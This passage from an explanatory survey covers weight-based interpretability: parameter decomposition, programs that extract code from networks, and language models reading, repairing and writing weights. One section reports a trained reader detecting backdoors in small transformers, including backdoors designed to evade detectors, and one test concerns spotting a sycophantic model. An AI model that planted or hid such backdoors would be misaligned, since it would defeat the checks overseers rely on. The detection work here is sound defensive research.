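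Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no description that passes. Many have effects too small to measure reliably, but even among those with large effects, only about a quarter passed the stricter test. Others may need a richer kind of description. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when the functions received only the current token, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the functions also received the eight preceding tokens. These Python functions also cannot express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points. A weight without a passing description is therefore not necessarily meaningless, but nobody could yet reconstruct one of these networks from descriptions of its weights.

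Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. It can still add detail to a reading based on activations. For example, one hidden unit in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, including some for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### A transformer small enough to draw

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) shortened the network's vectors instead of removing weights. Their transformer has one layer, one attention head, 32 hidden units and about 250 weights in total. Every vector passed between its parts has only two values, so they could plot it as a point on a plane.

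The network reads up to eight tokens, each a number from 0 to 10 or a plus sign. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number, so 5, 3, 8, 7, + should give 8. In Mahajne and Moldwin's account, the embedding places the plus sign far from the numbers, spreads out the even numbers and bunches the odd ones together. When the network reaches a plus sign, attention gives more weight to even numbers than to odd ones and to later positions than to earlier ones, so the network copies a vector mainly from the most recent even number. Adding this vector moves the point for the plus sign into a region of the plane where the network outputs that number.

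"Fully" here means that a reader can see every vector without compressing it first. Mahajne and Moldwin plotted all 96 combinations of token and position, then followed the sequence 4, 1, +, 4, 6, 9, 5, + through each step to the answer, 6. In their discussion they claim only "near-complete interpretability", and only for the embedding and attention. They mapped which points lead to which outputs but did not explain how the 32 hidden units produce that map.

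Mahajne and Moldwin report no ablations and trained only one network. Their reading is plausible and detailed, but it has passed fewer tests than the rotation reading of modular addition. It also lacks the estimate ARC would require of how often the network is wrong. It explains the trained network itself, but they acknowledge that two values per vector would be far too few for a language model.

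### Layers that multiply

A bilinear layer is an MLP without the ReLU or similar function that stops a reader from multiplying the weight matrices together. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Pearce and colleagues showed in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) that standard algebra can break down what such a layer computes using only its weights.

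Take XOR with inputs of −1 and +1. A single bilinear unit can compute x₁x₂, which is −1 when the inputs differ and +1 when they match. Without biases, every output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs, so a table with an entry for each pair of inputs describes it completely:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 |

The eigenvectors of this table are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. This gives

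x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

These are the same two squared sums that the margin theorem gave for XOR. The table also removes the ambiguity of the raw weights, because it stays the same if we reorder the hidden units, or if we multiply one of a unit's two sums by 10 and divide the other by 10.

In a larger layer, the eigenvalues show which directions matter most for an output. Pearce and colleagues found that a few directions often sufficed in image classifiers and small language models. They also used the weights to construct images that fool a classifier.

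The method works directly on only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and three can multiply eight, so the table of pairs no longer covers every interaction. Applying the method to a language model with ordinary MLPs would require training a new model, so this method too would explain a substitute for the original model.

### Splitting a trained network into components

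Parameter decomposition starts from the weights of an existing network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long list and look for shorter descriptions of its parts. Each part, or component, is itself a list of the same length, usually with many zeros. Training adjusts the components to meet three aims:

- They add up to the network's weights.
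- As few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which means that it involves few layers and few directions within them.

The triangle network from the previous section shows what a good answer looks like. These are its storing weights:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stored number | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second stored number | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

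The natural components are the three columns, each with zeros in place of the other two. They add up to the whole table. When only the first feature is present, removing the other two components changes nothing, because the outputs for those features are zero. Splitting a column would work less well, because the second column without its −0.5 would recover only about three-quarters of its feature.

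In attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of the most important ones and trained those to reproduce the output. In a network that stored five features in two numbers, the method recovered one component for each feature, but the components were about 10% too small. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only if the researcher chooses roughly the right number of components to keep.

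*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with both problems. It splits each table of weights separately into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, but each piece can be described with only 2,000 numbers.

For every input, a small trained network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. Training pushes the importances towards zero while requiring the output of the network being split to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full. When a piece has an importance of 0, the output must stay the same whatever fraction of that piece remains and however the other unimportant pieces are scaled.

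Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method 20 pieces on the network with five features, and it used five. These pointed in almost exactly the right directions, and their average size was within 1% of the correct value. A harder network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units. In the table that feeds the hidden units, the method found 100 pieces, one for each input, and each piece relied on the same hidden units as the original network for that input.

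The two methods gave different results for the table of weights that leads out of the hidden units. The earlier method split it into about 100 components, one for each input. The later method found 50 pieces that always act together and so amount to a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep. But they were not sure of the right answer beforehand, so this is a weaker test than one on a compiled network, whose procedure is known for certain.

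### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied an improved version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split all 24 weight tables in its layers but left the embedding and output tables whole. Of the 38,912 pieces available, the method used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each position in the text.

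The main improvement was to search for the most damaging ways to remove unimportant pieces, in addition to trying random ones. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition explained that someone who can choose what to remove from a large network can make the side effects cancel and get almost any result from very few parts. An explanation is harder to fake if it has to hold under removals chosen to break it.

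Many pieces have recognisable roles; for example, one responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to "it". Most pieces in the attention layers spread across several heads, which suggests that a head is often the wrong unit to study. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. They also edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, further training of the same model went better when it adjusted only a piece associated with German.

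The full set of pieces, together with a small remainder, adds up exactly to the original weights, so this method does describe the existing network. The claim that a few pieces are enough for each input is much less exact:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
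| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it performed equally well. A reader who studies only the important pieces is studying a noticeably worse model. It is no better than the original was after 12% of its training, and it gives the right next token about a fifth less probability. It also withstands only a limited search for damaging removals. After 20 steps of the search, its text still made some sense, but after 160 steps its predictions were almost unrelated to the original's. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey argue that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable.

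This appears to be the largest language model whose layers anyone had split completely by late 2026. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, but its main comparison covers only one of the model's tables. The method learns features from the model's activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one piece of the table. A piece is on only when its feature is active, and the active pieces must together reproduce the table's output, so training does not have to track effects through all the later layers.

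Cao and colleagues tested whether each piece responds to one kind of text. They showed a language model five passages, four of which activated the piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For one table of weights in Gemma-2-2B, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with pieces from the method of Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights, because including it gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces therefore approximate what the table does on ordinary text and can leave some of its weights unexplained.

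## Programs and language models as readers of weights

After researchers split a network into thousands of pieces, they still have to describe each one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model do this, one weight at a time. Other researchers have tried to automate the whole process of reading the weights, first with a fixed procedure and more recently by giving a language model all the weights and asking what the network does.

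### From a trained network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe MIPS, a program that turns a trained recurrent network into Python code. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes on a task and looks for the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes. Like the residual stream, the hidden state has many equivalent forms, and MIPS looks for one that leaves few connections. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
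3. It runs the network, groups the hidden states into clusters and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. This resembles the automaton extraction of the 1990s.
4. It searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output, and puts them in a loop.

In binary addition, the network receives one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. Its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With c and d for the two incoming digits, the program is:

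new a = b XOR c XOR d
new b = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, otherwise 0

The output is a, and b is the carry. For 3 + 1, or 011 + 001 in binary, it works like this:

| Digits c and d | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from right to left, the outputs give 100, which is 4. Primozic expected to find this method in the feedforward adder but didn't. That network received all the digits at once, whereas a recurrent network that sees one column at a time has to remember the carry. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the Python program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which could still become inaccurate on inputs much longer than those it was tested on.

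The simplification step makes a big difference to the code. Without it, MIPS wrote a program full of constants such as 198 and −187 for a network that adds up the last five numbers. With it, the program passes the numbers along through five variables and outputs their sum.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. Michaud and colleagues had left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 tasks MIPS failed to read a network that had been trained successfully. In some cases noise put a few wrong entries in the table of states, and no exact formula fitted, although a person might have seen past the errors. In others the network stored a quantity on a continuous scale, so there were no clusters to find. MIPS handled a running sum modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or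 8. It also failed on the running maximum, which ARC later read by hand from two units of its 432-weight network.

### Giving a language model the weights as text

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them or what weights a new one should have. They call this weight-space programming. The experiments differed a great deal in what Astra was allowed to do. Some gave it only the printed numbers, while others let it write Python or run the network. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, honnibal (2026) objects that the announcement makes these experiments sound alike.

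| Task | Could Astra run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | | |
| Name the game that a network plays | No | 4 of 4 networks |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | No | 3 of 3 networks |
| Name a small language model's training language | No | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Find the same models' copying heads | No | Exact in all 3 models |
| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | No | 0 of 4 attempts |
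| The same, with attention patterns | Partly | 3 of 3 pairs |
| **Repairing** | | |
| Fix a simulated car that never clears a ramp | No | 0% to 100% success |
| Improve a small language model at mathematics | Yes | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| **Writing** | | |
| Play three simple video games | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Play Go on a 9×9 board | Yes | Beat a trained network of the same size |

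A sycophantic model is one that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers most of the reading results weaker than the others because they rest on three or four networks each. The game networks also had unusually readable inputs. Each input was one cell of a grid, and the prompt explained which inputs showed the player's piece, which showed moving objects, and so on. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to plot the size of the first-layer weights for each cell. In the plot for Breakout, the weights for the player's piece stand out along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Astra had to find this pattern by reading numbers, but it needed only the first layer and the labels.

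The image generators' answers can be read from their last layer. It connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights already look like rough pictures. Astra described every shape as an outline, although the networks draw filled shapes.

The copying heads are better evidence because researchers can check an answer by running the network and measuring where each head attends. These are the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found, and Astra found them by the same method, multiplying weight tables together. This shows that a language model can apply a known technique to a new network without help, but not that it can read weights in a way people can't.

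### What the answers were based on

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and mostly new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, asked most questions three to five times and included ten untrained networks. Claude recognised all ten as untrained.

Claude named three of four Atari games from their networks' weights, and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. The networks received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a grid, so their weights contained no picture to find. Claude looked for bytes with unusually large weights and for patterns in the output layer. In the Freeway network, for example, every action that moves up had a positive bias, and the game consists mainly of moving up across a road. For Pong and Breakout, Claude matched the important bytes to published maps of the console's memory that it remembered.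 Kundu describes finding the bytes as reading and naming them as recall. Claude remembered no map that fitted the Ms. Pac-Man network, and failed all five attempts to name that game.

On four simple control tasks, Claude mostly based its answers on the shape of the network. Kundu had added dummy inputs and outputs to give all four networks the same shape, but accidentally chose the usual shape for a task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In a second version with another shape, it wrongly named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed the unused inputs and answered correctly. Training does not change the weights on an input that is always zero, so they keep their random starting values. Claude could therefore have counted the real inputs by examining the weights, but it usually did not.

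The contrast was sharpest for the small language models. Kundu trained one on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English, then removed the layers that link the vectors to characters. In all 15 runs, Claude included the right head in its list of copying heads but gave the training language as English, which was wrong for two of the three models. It noticed a useful clue, that the Python model seemed to distinguish far more characters than the other two, but explained the difference away. Similarly, it said every time that a network that draws circles was drawing handwritten digits.

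Claude did better than Astra on sycophancy, picking the right model in all six runs without executing either model. Kundu had given it the table linking vectors to words, which let it see that some heads in one model were better at copying answer letters. But there were only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The heads Claude named also failed Kundu's test, which measured whether they attended to the user's suggestion. When Claude could inspect attention patterns, the heads it named passed in all six runs.

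Ahmed's *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tested more directly whether the names come from the weights. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Three were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of images in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude identified the dataset and noticed that the output weights divide the ten outputs into these two groups.

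Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicle classes were numbered 2, 4, 5 and 7, which does not affect how the network processes images. Claude found the vehicle group in its new place but still used the names from the usual order, so it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. The numbering would not have mattered if Claude had worked out from the weights what each output responds to.

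Claude made a similar mistake with a network trained on satellite images, which was 99.57% accurate. Claude decided that the network classified animals. It correctly found that a feature for dark green raised output 4, but it labeled that output "frog" when the actual class was trees.

Claude's arithmetic was often very good. For example, it worked out that one network had trained for only about three steps. The network stored averages that started at 1 and kept 90% of their old value at each step, so after three steps 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value would be left. Many of the stored numbers were close to 0.729.

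Ahmed also scrambled the values within each table of weights, which destroyed what the network had learned. Claude's confidence fell from 90% to 45%, but its best guess was still CIFAR-10 and it did not detect the scrambling. This makes Claude's result on Kundu's ten untrained networks less impressive. In several of those cases Claude recognised the standard range of starting values, which scrambled weights from a trained network no longer have, so it may have been recognising untouched starting values rather than the absence of a learned procedure.

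Kundu set rules in advance and repeated the attempts, which makes it hard to select lucky answers, but repeating a question about one Breakout network gives little evidence about others. The rules also couldn't prevent the mistake with LunarLander's shape. Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the renumbering and the scrambling, so the results show that these errors happen but not how often. Claude also had no calculator or code, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. With Python it might have traced more of the network, as it did for the copying heads. Neither study used the same networks as Takehi and colleagues, so neither can show whether Astra reads weights better than Claude.

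### Repairs that do not need a full diagnosis

A successful repair looks like stronger evidence of understanding than a correct name. In one of Kundu's tests, a network had to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires swinging back and forth to build up speed. The network always pushed right and never got the car out. Claude correctly saw that the output layer always favoured pushing right, then turned one hidden unit into a detector for the direction of motion, tanh(1000v), where v is the velocity, and gave it enough weight to override everything else. The repaired network pushed the car whichever way it was already moving, and each of the five attempted repairs succeeded in at least 99.9% of test runs.

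This is a textbook solution to the task. Four of the five repairs disconnected the trained hidden units, so those repairs would work equally well whatever the units had learned. For a spacecraft that hovered instead of landing, Claude rebuilt from memory a controller that comes with the simulator. Takehi and colleagues' car repair kept more of the original network. It added a path that gets the car over the ramp and then switches off, leaving the trained network to drive.

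The most widely discussed repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. This happened in 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction in the residual stream associated with repetition. It then subtracted multiples of this direction from the output weights of 64 hidden units in each of two MLP layers. The edit changed 131,072 weights (2 layers × 64 units × 1,024 output weights per unit), or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that ran out of space fell to 33%.

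*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a form of activation steering, an existing technique that changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction. If the hidden units have activations h, the edit changes the layer's output from Wh to Wh − (u·h)v, where v is the looping direction and u lists the multiples. The edit therefore pushes against looping by an amount that depends on how active the chosen units are. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports a similar result from choosing the weights with a standard optimisation method, which took minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

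Claude repaired the same model differently in Kundu's replication. It changed the final step, where the model chooses its next token, instead of editing the looping direction. It made the choice more random and adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker for the end of the reasoning. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how often Claude could run the model. The extra randomness alone raised it to about 21%. Two quite different edits fixed the same problem, so a successful edit doesn't show that the reader has found the cause. Neither Astra nor Claude could much improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, which suggests that the edits removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability.

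### A language model trained to read weights

Astra and Claude had no special training for this work. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't train one network to interpret the weights of another, and notes that most attempts had looked for facts such as a network's accuracy or training settings. In the more ambitious *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000 weights. They used a different transformer at every training step so that the language model could not memorise them.

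The reader first had to learn to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations and add up the products. Its accuracy stayed at chance for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to 92%, much like that of networks that grok modular addition. When it had to work through a whole MLP at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The reader had found a shortcut, which was to ignore the MLP's weights and use only the MLP's input. The MLP adds its output to its input, and Kabra and colleagues found that this shortcut gives the right answer 45.1% of the time.

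They overcame this by splitting up the calculation. The reader now did one multiplication at a time, and ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and passed on the results. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%. However, the code supplied the order of the steps, which is much of what a reading has to explain, and predicting a network's outputs does not describe how the network computes them.

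In a second experiment, the reader answered questions about oddities in the weights, such as whether a network had dead units. Kabra and colleagues trained it only on networks with harmless defects, then tested whether its answers could reveal backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the trojans Casper planted. Each score below is the chance that a network with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

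| Backdoor | Best hand-made detector | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Designed to evade the detectors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Very weak | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The hand-made detector looks for signs of one kind of attack and fails on others, while the trained reader detects all four kinds moderately well. In a test with only standard backdoors, it caught 94% of them but flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

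Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. Consistent with this, they found that a reader that had first learned to simulate transformers was worse at finding backdoors than one trained from scratch, with an overall score of 0.73 compared with 0.81.

### Writing weights from scratch

Building a working network from a reading is one of the stricter tests of that reading. The writing experiments don't test a reading this way, because the language model starts from the task and has no trained network to explain.

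Astra wrote a Breakout network that scored 517 points on average, compared with 25 for a network trained for 500 million steps. According to Maier, Astra first designed a program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated that program into weights. Maier considers this a real ability but not evidence that Astra understands weights produced by training. He also points out that nobody compared the network with the same program written as ordinary code.

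In Kundu's replication, Claude balanced a pole on a moving cart with a network that used only six nonzero weights out of 4,610. One hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, with weights of 1, 1.7, 19 and 3.5, and the sign of the sum decides which way to push. This network got a perfect score. Claude knew no good formula for swinging up a two-part arm, and its networks for that task did worse than one trained for only 100,000 steps. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 also relied on hand-crafted techniques that predate deep learning when it wrote a classifier for handwritten digits.

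Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, made readability part of the task. Their language models wrote code that sets a transformer's weights directly, with no training allowed, and revised the code over dozens of rounds based on the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 13 tasks twice each, including multiplication, sorting and changing the format of dates. All 26 networks were correct on all 2,000 new examples.

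One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B by replacing them with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, over and over. This keeps the greatest common divisor the same, and for 12 and 8 it goes

(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0).

Three ReLU units can carry out each step. For example, ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) is the difference, and ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B) is the smaller number. The network repeats the step 1,000 times, which is exactly the number of steps needed for 999 and 1, so the same weights would give a wrong answer for 5,000 and 1. A reader can predict this failure from the procedure, but the test could not reveal it because it used only numbers of up to three digits.

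Language tasks have no such known procedure, and the networks for them were much cruder. The network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative detects 1,515 word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

To check that the networks were understandable, Mehta and colleagues had Claude describe each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the network from the description. The rebuilt networks were 100% accurate on all 13 tasks, but accuracy alone proves little because Claude could already solve these tasks without a description. The descriptions clearly passed on the design, since the rebuilt networks had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals, while networks built without a description had about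 2,000 times as many. But the same model wrote the networks, described them, rebuilt them and checked whether they were interpretable, so a person might find them harder to follow.

A hand-written network that adds correctly doesn't explain how a trained one adds. AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, accepts both kinds. The programmer of a hand-coded entry already knows its procedure, but someone still has to work out the procedure of a trained entry of the same size, and the two may have little in common. A programmer would naturally write an adder that carries digits, but Primozic's trained adder turned the numbers into waves. Researchers still disagree about how language models add two-digit numbers, and a hand-written adder wouldn't settle that disagreement.
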